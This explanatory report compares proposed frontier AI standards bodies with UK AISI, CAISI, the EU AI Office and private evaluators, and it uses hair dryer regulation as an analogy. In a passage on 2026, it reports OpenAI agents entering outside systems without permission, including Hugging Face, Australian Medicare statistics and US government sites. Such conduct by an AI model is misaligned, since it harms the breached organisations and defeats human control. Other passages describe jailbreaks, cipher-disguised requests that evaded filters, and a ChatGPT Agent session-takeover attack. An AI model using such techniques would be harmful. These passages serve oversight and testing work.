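# Proposals for an international standards body for frontier AI, compared with existing testing institutes

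## The four jobs of oversight, and who writes AI standards today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2026, AI companies, heads of government and the UN Secretary-General all called for common standards or oversight for these models, and several of them wanted a new body to provide it. Governments already have institutes that test frontier models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's CAISI, though mostly by agreement with the developers and without power to stop a release. What would a new body add to the work of these institutes?

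How an international standards body for frontier AI would compare with existing testing institutes depends on which part of oversight it would take on. Overseeing a product involves four jobs: writing a standard (an agreed written rule for how to do, measure or judge something), testing the product against it, certifying the result, and enforcing the rule when a product falls short. In most industries, different organisations do these jobs. People arguing about AI often treat them as one, so a much simpler machine is a useful first example.

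### Who does what for a hair dryer

A hair dryer blows air across bare, live heating wires, and people use it beside sinks and baths. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) knew of 110 electrocutions between 1980 and 1986 from dryers that had touched water, or 15.7 a year, according to its *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011).

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private safety organisation, wrote the voluntary standard for household hair dryers. From October 1987 the standard required protection against shock if a dryer fell into water while switched off. From January 1991 it also covered dryers that were switched on. Manufacturers now meet the requirement with a circuit interrupter in the plug, which cuts the current in a fraction of a second.

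Electrical goods are tested at several points in a product's life. Under the international scheme for electrical equipment, according to IECEE's *Testing laboratories*, an accepted laboratory examines samples of the product, usually destroying them. The manufacturer runs a lighter check on every appliance it makes, and inspectors test random samples from the market. Certification is based on the laboratory's work. UL and a competitor, Intertek, publish directories of suppliers whose dryers comply, and in 2010 the two directories listed 58 suppliers under the household standard. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes an agreement under which participating countries accept one another's test results and certificates.

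The state handles enforcement. According to the CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*, the agency can order a company to repair or replace an unprotected dryer or refund the buyer. A manufacturer that fails to report the hazard faces civil and possibly criminal penalties, and an unprotected dryer is barred from entering the country.

Deaths fell to 9.75 a year in 1987–1990, then to 1.71 a year in 1991–1997 and 0.3 a year in 1998–2007. Most of that fall came long before the federal rule took effect in July 2011, when the CPSC estimated that more than 95% of dryers on sale already complied. The rule had to come later because the law lets the agency list a hazard in this way only if a voluntary standard already exists, has reduced injuries and has substantial compliance. The voluntary standard did not achieve the fall alone. Unprotected dryers were the subject of 30 recalls between 1991 and 2010,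 and in 2002 the agency warned manufacturers in writing that it considered such dryers defective.

The law also requires that the defect be easy to observe, which limits the comparison with AI. A customs officer can recognise a large, block-shaped plug, and the 2011 rule does not require manufacturers to test or certify their hair dryers. A dangerous capability in an AI model is not visible in this way and has to be searched for, so enforcement for frontier models depends much more on testing than it does for hair dryers.

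The term "standards body" usually refers to an organisation that writes standards and leaves the other jobs of oversight to others. The best-known example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), issues no certificates and forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. Independent certification bodies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers.

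People who favour "an international standards body for AI" can disagree about much of what it would do, and the proposals of 2026 include work beyond writing standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded self-regulatory body, a type of organisation that both writes and enforces rules for its members. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes dividing the work among several organisations. An industry foundation would turn general standards into criteria, third parties would check whether products conform, and a stronger CAISI would join a network of national institutes that evaluate models and recognise trusted evidence.

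### Who writes standards for AI

Many organisations already write AI standards. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO dates the committee's creation to 2017, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) described a programme that includes terminology, data quality, trustworthiness, testing and ethical concerns. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), an Oxford study that drew on 50 interviews with standards experts, reports that 45 countries take part and 25 more observe. China is an active member, and a Chinese expert led one of the committee's working groups in 2024.

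The committee's standard ISO/IEC 42001 is among the few international AI standards that companies have begun to use. It is a management standard, meaning it covers how an organisation runs its processes. A company could be certified under it without anyone having tested how much its latest model would help someone build a weapon.

A project that opened in the United States in June 2026 comes closer to that concern. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, began work on a framework for "managing unique risks from frontier AI", with cyberattacks and biological threats as its leading examples. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI helped to found, endorsed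 the project in the announcement, and the programme for ANSI's July summit listed him as moderator of its session on the project. The result would be an American standard, but ISO allows a national member to propose its own standard as the basis for an international one.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is the third of the large international standards organisations. Roberts and Ziosi note that its AI standards deal mostly with the use of AI inside networks, so it has had little bearing on frontier risk to date.

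The newest entrant is the Appia Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced it on June 17, the day after ANSI's notice. Appia starts from the general standards of organisations like ISO and aims to give assessors test criteria, evaluation guidelines and definitions of the components to assess. Companies further down the supply chain are supposed to be able to reuse a developer's evidence. If a developer shows that its model meets the relevant modules, a bank that builds a product on the model would need to assess only its own part.

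Appia has 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The group also includes industrial customers, an AI insurer and companies that sell assessments. Members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them, according to Nemko Digital, a member. This is a sensible way to collect expertise, but it means developers help write the criteria for judging their own models. Appia's work would make certification easier, but it gives nobody the power to require it.

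### How a consensus standard comes about

ISO's procedure is slow by design. A national standards body usually makes the proposal, and the members of the relevant committee vote on it over three months. Approval requires a simple majority and at least five members willing to support the work actively and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group, where they serve as individuals rather than national delegates, and redraft the text until they agree. The committee then sends the text to its participating countries for comments and a vote, and repeats this step if necessary.

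The draft then goes to every ISO member for another three-month vote. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final yes-or-no vote, under the same thresholds, takes two months. The three ballots add up to eight months, not counting drafting time.

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity, but a determined group can still delay a text for a long time. According to the same guide, standards take about three years to develop on average, and each must be reviewed at least every five years.

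For the AI management standard, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1 records an advisory group in October 2019, approval of a study justifying the standard in April 2020, and approval of the project plan that October. Two years later, the committee still listed it as a project. There are faster routes, including one in which an outside organisation drafts a specification and submits it to ISO for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with the pace of AI development, and warn that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the resulting standard.

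ISO standards are voluntary by default. A regulator can write one into law, but that makes it mandatory only in the regulator's jurisdiction. For many organisations, a voluntary standard becomes a requirement through a customer's contract, according to IACET (2026), an accreditor of training providers. Government purchasing rules can have the same effect. In the European Union, companies may ignore the official European standards, but those that follow them are presumed to comply with the law, so most will find following them the easiest route.

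### What the Oxford interviews found

People who work in and around this system doubt that it can deal with the newest AI. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed credited the established organisations for their reputation, careful procedures and broad international membership, but also described low take-up of AI standards. Take-up is low because safety standards mostly benefit people other than the developers who adopt them. A railway company that ignores the standard gauge cannot run its trains on its neighbours' tracks, but a developer that ignores a safety standard loses nothing technically. Developers therefore need outside pressure to adopt one, whether from law, customers or reputation.

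Participation was uneven. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Each country has one vote in ISO, but some interviewees said that multinational companies place experts on several national committees at once. One estimate was that newcomers need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Wider participation also has a drawback, because people who join late reopen points that the group had nearly settled. The study found that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent, though OpenAI now lists the joint ISO/IEC committee among the groups in which it participates.

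Interviewees also warned that a certificate might lose its value soon after an assessor issues it, because developers keep changing their models. Certifying the developer may make more sense than certifying the model, but it has the same problem as management standards, since sound procedures are only indirect evidence of what a given model can do.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards organisations should stick to "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-understood problems and general procedures, and leave detailed technical specifications to newer, quicker groups, including industry consortia and government testing institutes. A standard with dimensions and performance requirements is enough to build and test a shipping container, but a comparable standard for an advanced model would still leave somebody to specify the tests, which change quickly. The two sides would need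 to work together closely, but the study found weak links between standards organisations and the testing institutes. Consistent with this, ISO's list of the joint committee's outside partners includes the consortium MLCommons, the OECD and the World Economic Forum, but no government testing institute.

These findings may not all carry over to frontier risk. The study's detailed case was fairness in language models, which Roberts and Ziosi say was not meant to be representative. Fairness is unusually contentious. One interviewee said that a rule of thumb from US discrimination practice would be illegal to apply in Britain. Governments probably disagree less about whether a chatbot should help someone make a pathogen, although how much risk to accept still depends on values. The finding about speed transfers more readily because it concerns the procedure rather than the subject. If it holds,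 a new body that only wrote consensus standards would add little to what exists. The larger gaps are in detailed test methods and in the authority to act on a result.

### Why 2026, and what to ask of any arrangement

Two developments made these gaps pressing. Models were improving quickly, and ANSI cited their "accelerating capabilities" when it announced the June project. Then a run of disclosures showed that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had entered outside computer systems without permission. In July, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agent behind a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had also accessed four other services. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, described four further attempts in May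 and June during routine data-gathering. One reached non-public Australian Medicare statistics, and Australia criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to notify it. The agents also targeted US government websites, including those of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*). OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had accessed some government data (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*). By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to a Reuters report on Slashdot (*OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026). Two weeks later it disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated critical, after taking months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).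 According to Moon, the activity on US government sites happened during testing, so an inspection timed to a model's public release could have come too late to prevent it.

Six questions bring out the differences between one arrangement and another:

1. Who gives the body its mandate? UL needed nobody's permission to write a standard for hair dryers, but the CPSC needed an act of Congress to enforce it.
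2. Who pays for it?
3. Which models do its testers see, and when? They might get access before a developer uses a model internally, shortly before release, or only once the public has it.
4. What does it publish, and what stays between the testers and the developer?
5. What follows a failed test? For a hair dryer the answer can be a recall or a refund. For a frontier model it could be anything from a private letter to a ban on release.
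6. Which countries does it cover? A rule that binds developers in one country does nothing about a model from another, unless the first country can control its import or use.

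## What government AI testing institutes do and what powers they have

UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office do most of the government work on frontier models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, employ scientists who test models that developers choose to share. The EU AI Office also has technical staff, but it is a regulator within the European Commission, which can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

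### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it on security risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to a minister. It has no legal powers of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

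Taxpayers fund UK AISI, and its budget is large for its field. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the $10 million that CAISI receives. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a further £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting them despite paying less than private companies.

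The testers study whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, how much it can do without supervision, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. They see some closed models before release, by agreement with the developer, but need no agreement for open-weight models because anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models lets the institute evaluate the work of developers that would never sign an agreement with Britain, but only after release.

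UK AISI publishes research papers, a report on trends in frontier AI and accounts of some individual tests, but it gives the details of a weakness to the developer in private. It also comments on the state of the field. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

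A bad test result has no automatic consequence. The institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway.

Most frontier developers are American, which leaves UK AISI exposed to decisions in Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then dropped its objection, and developers could again give Britain early access, according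 to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will keep its privileged access.

### A pre-release test from agreement to report

The British and American institutes published a joint account of the 2024 test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes it a good example of the procedure. In August 2024 the US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into reducing risks.

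Anthropic then gave both institutes early access to the new model. Their teams ran separate but complementary tests of its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and of the strength of its safeguards. They compared the results with those of earlier models to see how much this release would add to what people could already do. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on October 22, and the public report followed on November 19.

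In the safeguard tests, the American team tried jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) that were already public. Most of them got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes noted that other AI systems had the same weakness, and cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. The agreements did not require Anthropic to fix the weakness before release.

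A developer can say no at every stage of such a test. It can decline to sign an agreement, or sign one and hold back a particular model. It can give testers a few days of access instead of a few weeks, or refuse to supply a version with the safeguards removed. After the test, it can disagree with the findings and release the model on schedule. Developers have still mostly cooperated. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had carried out about 40 evaluations.

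One reason to cooperate is that the institutes find flaws developers have missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened those protections in response.

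Anthropic described similar work in the same month. Government testers had disguised harmful requests, for example with simple ciphers, so that the company's filters missed them. One especially broad jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards to block the whole class of attack. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests.

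These examples are good evidence that the institutes can improve a safeguard when the developer wants them to. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a fix would be expensive or delay a launch, because the detailed accounts come from the developers, who have little reason to publicise a warning they ignored.

### CAISI and its changing mission

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

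In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the institute's voluntary agreements but concentrated on risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also began assessing foreign models and took on opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

In autumn 2026 the centre adopted its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change seems to reflect President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" more than any new idea about testing. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the new term to the department's emails, speeches, websites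 and official titles.

CAISI has no founding statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A House committee approved the bill in June. Without such a law, the centre's mandate depends largely on whoever runs the Commerce Department and the White House.

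CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director of CAISI since then.

The centre has also moved closer to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, Lutnick invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre around April. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials said that the centre's staff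 had been asked to report there informally, according to ABC News.

Observers disagree about whether this will help the centre. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that displease the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money. The critics can point out that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered its findings. In August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped.

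### How the US government held up releases in summer 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credits American success in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

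The order created no licensing system. Alston Privacy's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for AI models. Within four weeks, however, the government had delayed models from two developers.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside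 or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to issues with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's comparison, if sound, suggests the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, but it doesn't show how the company behaved when the government raised the problem.

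The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but the Commerce Department's letter kept the limits on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The government removed the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

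During the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI agreed but wrote that the arrangement should not become "the long-term default". In early July the White House cleared a wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

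The government had published no criteria for either decision. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described it as an informal system without consistent rules. Critics also objected that companies had no way to appeal. The June order's process would only partly address these objections, because the measurements behind its threshold are classified.

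A White House official said in July that testing was voluntary and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with the export controls on Anthropic. In the same story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), an unnamed person familiar with the plans said that developers would in future need explicit approval for the partners who get early access.

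### What part CAISI played in those decisions

The developers' statements suggest that CAISI's role was limited to testing. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, and its announcement does not include CAISI's results. But if its summary is fair, the restrictions are very unlikely to have been based on a CAISI finding that Fable 5's safeguards were weak overall. According to Anthropic, the report from Amazon prompted the restrictions.

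The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed the restrictions on Anthropic, but a separate branch of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export controls. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that CAISI decided to impose or lift the restrictions.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentioned only "the U.S. government". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the request to limit the release came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CAISI may well have done some of the technical testing before the launch, since it had an agreement with OpenAI, but the White House cleared the release.

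Testers and decision-makers may have been less separate than this suggests. The request reportedly came from the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage CAISI about two months earlier. A CAISI finding could therefore have influenced the decision without appearing in any public document. Even so, the authority to delay a release belonged to other parts of the government.

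### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office within its own administration in early 2024, with funding from the EU budget and a planned staff of about 140. The office draws its authority from the EU's AI Act, which binds any developer offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. An American developer can sell in Britain without working with UK AISI, but it must comply with the AI Act to sell in the EU.

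All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the office can learn about a model while it is still in training.

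A developer can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to send the office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model. The developer does the testing and writes the report itself, so the office starts from the company's evidence.

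When that evidence is not enough, the Commission can demand documents and further information. If these do not settle whether a developer has complied, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

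If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. Confidentiality rules cover the business secrets the office sees, so a developer's full risk report does not have to become public.

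The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. At the start of December 2026, the enforcement powers were four months old, too new to have produced a body of decided cases. It remains unclear how much testing the office will do itself, and how readily the Commission would withdraw a popular model against the wishes of its developer and perhaps of the US government. The law still gives the Commission more leverage than UK AISI has, because a developer that refuses a formal request from the Commission risks a large fine rather than some loss of goodwill.

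### The international network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like UK AISI in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, and say Britain often helped set them up. Many of these institutes meet through a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, which takes part through the Commission.

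In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. Having one member coordinate is a much lighter arrangement than a treaty organisation's permanent secretariat, which has its own staff and budget.

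Members of the network compare methods, share research and have run several joint tests. They have no treaty, and the network cannot bind them, so a member can ignore a joint finding it disagrees with. The network also cannot admit a model to a market or require one member to accept another's results.

In practice, shared software may connect the institutes more than any agreement does. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Sharing software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, but the institutes still have to decide for themselves what result would be alarming.

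### Private evaluators

Developers also invite private organisations to test their models. The best known is METR, a California nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Apollo Research, a British organisation, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or its developer. Such groups can be quick and technically strong, but they depend on developers' permission at least as much as the government institutes do. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. Private evaluators are also beginning to compete with governments for work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name American nonprofits among the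 rivals that make it harder for UK AISI to stay relevant.

### Certificates and the power to stop a release

None of these bodies certifies that a frontier model is safe. UK AISI and CAISI report the results of a limited set of tests, and neither has an agreed standard for passing or failing a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI help set requirements for companies that evaluate AI. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of laboratories and inspectors in other industries, would certify the companies that met them. Buyers would then know that an assessor was competent, but the assessor would still lack a standard for judging the model. The AI Act provides for formal conformity assessments, but only for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as medical devices, and not for general-purpose models as such.

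None of the institutes can stop a release on its own authority. In the EU, a developer does not need prior approval to put a general-purpose model on the market. The AI Office can investigate, but an order to restrict or withdraw the model is legally an act of the Commission. In the United States, the institute that tests models has no such power, and the department above it had to use export controls, which come from trade law. Export controls are poorly suited to the job. They restricted who could use Anthropic's models without setting any standard for the models to meet, and they applied only to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 throughout.

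## The case for an industry-funded self-regulatory body

Anthropic and OpenAI complained that the government's June 2026 restrictions were excessive, and neither had known in advance what would trigger them. Over the following weeks, support grew for handing regulation to a private body funded by developers and supervised by a federal agency.

The usual model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. It reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can approve, edit or veto its rules (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Mark Thomas proposed an AI version in April. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) lists three key features of such self-regulatory bodies: compulsory membership, industry funding, and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what they do. Their rules have the force of law, and a member that disputes a decision can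 appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Congress has used the same design for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

### Money, staff and speed

The argument for industry funding starts with the salaries of people who can test a frontier model. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISI's entire budget of about $10 million would cover ten engineers and leave nothing for the computing power that large-scale testing also needs. The developers have plenty of engineers and computing power. Congress could in theory let a government regulator pay such salaries and charge the industry for them, but Thomas argues that it never does this for ordinary agencies, though it has done so repeatedly for self-regulatory bodies. Politically, Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, expects the White House to like a plan that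 costs taxpayers nothing.

The other main attraction is speed. If a legislature wrote particular tests into law, it would have to amend them whenever new models made them outdated. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking. People who build models also tend to be the first to know when a test has stopped being informative, and a private body that employs them could replace the test without waiting for a vote in Congress.

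Thomas also argues that a private nonprofit would be more politically independent than a federal regulator, because the president could not dismiss its board. Since the ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal regulator will follow the party in power. CAISI lost two directors between April and July, which shows why a developer might care about this independence.

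These arguments are stronger against some alternatives than others. A government can attract good testers without matching private salaries if it funds an institute well, as Britain has done with UK AISI, which can also change its tests without asking Parliament. So a private body would be only modestly faster than a well-funded testing institute, though it would have a larger advantage over a regulator bound by formal rulemaking. Thomas concedes that the need for a self-regulatory body is "contestable". His case depends on what the US Congress is likely to fund and permit, and decades of precedent support his view of Congress.

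### What Hassabis proposed

Google had adopted the idea before Hassabis published his own version. On June 25, the company's president of global affairs proposed that an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight set safety standards and verify voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Google's white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, calls this a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) and cites as precedents FINRA and the body that sets reliability rules for the North American power grid.

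Hassabis followed on July 14 with a personal essay. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the United States establish a "Standards Body", funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He went further in an interview with Axios, published as *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, saying he wanted independent members to hold a majority and the body to be running before the end of the year.

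The body would first decide which models to examine. It would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and a score on each, and a model that reached those scores would count as "Frontier-class". Models that scored lower, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The EU's AI Act instead sets its threshold by the computation used in training, which is easier to measure. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less of it.

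A developer with a frontier-class model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, protect the models from theft, vet key staff and fund enough safety research. Hassabis expects developers to want the label, which he told Axios would be a "prestige kind of asset". That may be true while the scheme is voluntary. Once the label came with a test that could keep a product off the market, some developers would probably prefer to keep their models just below the frontier threshold.

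At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in Trump's June order. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could take part by sharing its model a week before launch. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and other high-risk fields, and would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was involved. It would also test whether AI agents try to get around their safeguards or deceive people, and check for good practice, such as whether a model writes out its reasoning in words people can read. After release, developers would work with the body to fix critical weaknesses.

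The tests would change often, "perhaps quarterly to start", and the body would retire any that were outdated or too easy. At first it would develop tests with the developers, who have most of the expertise, so developers would be helping to write the tests for their own models. Later it would build its own held-out tests, which developers would not see in advance. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without changing how it behaves elsewhere. In a safety test, this could make a dangerous model look safe.

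Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", it would become compulsory, and no one could deploy a frontier model in the United States unless it had passed. The requirement could apply to open and closed models from any country. Hassabis does not say what score would count as a pass, or who would decide that the assessment had proved itself. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Kahn's readers that he accepted the practical reasons for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits.

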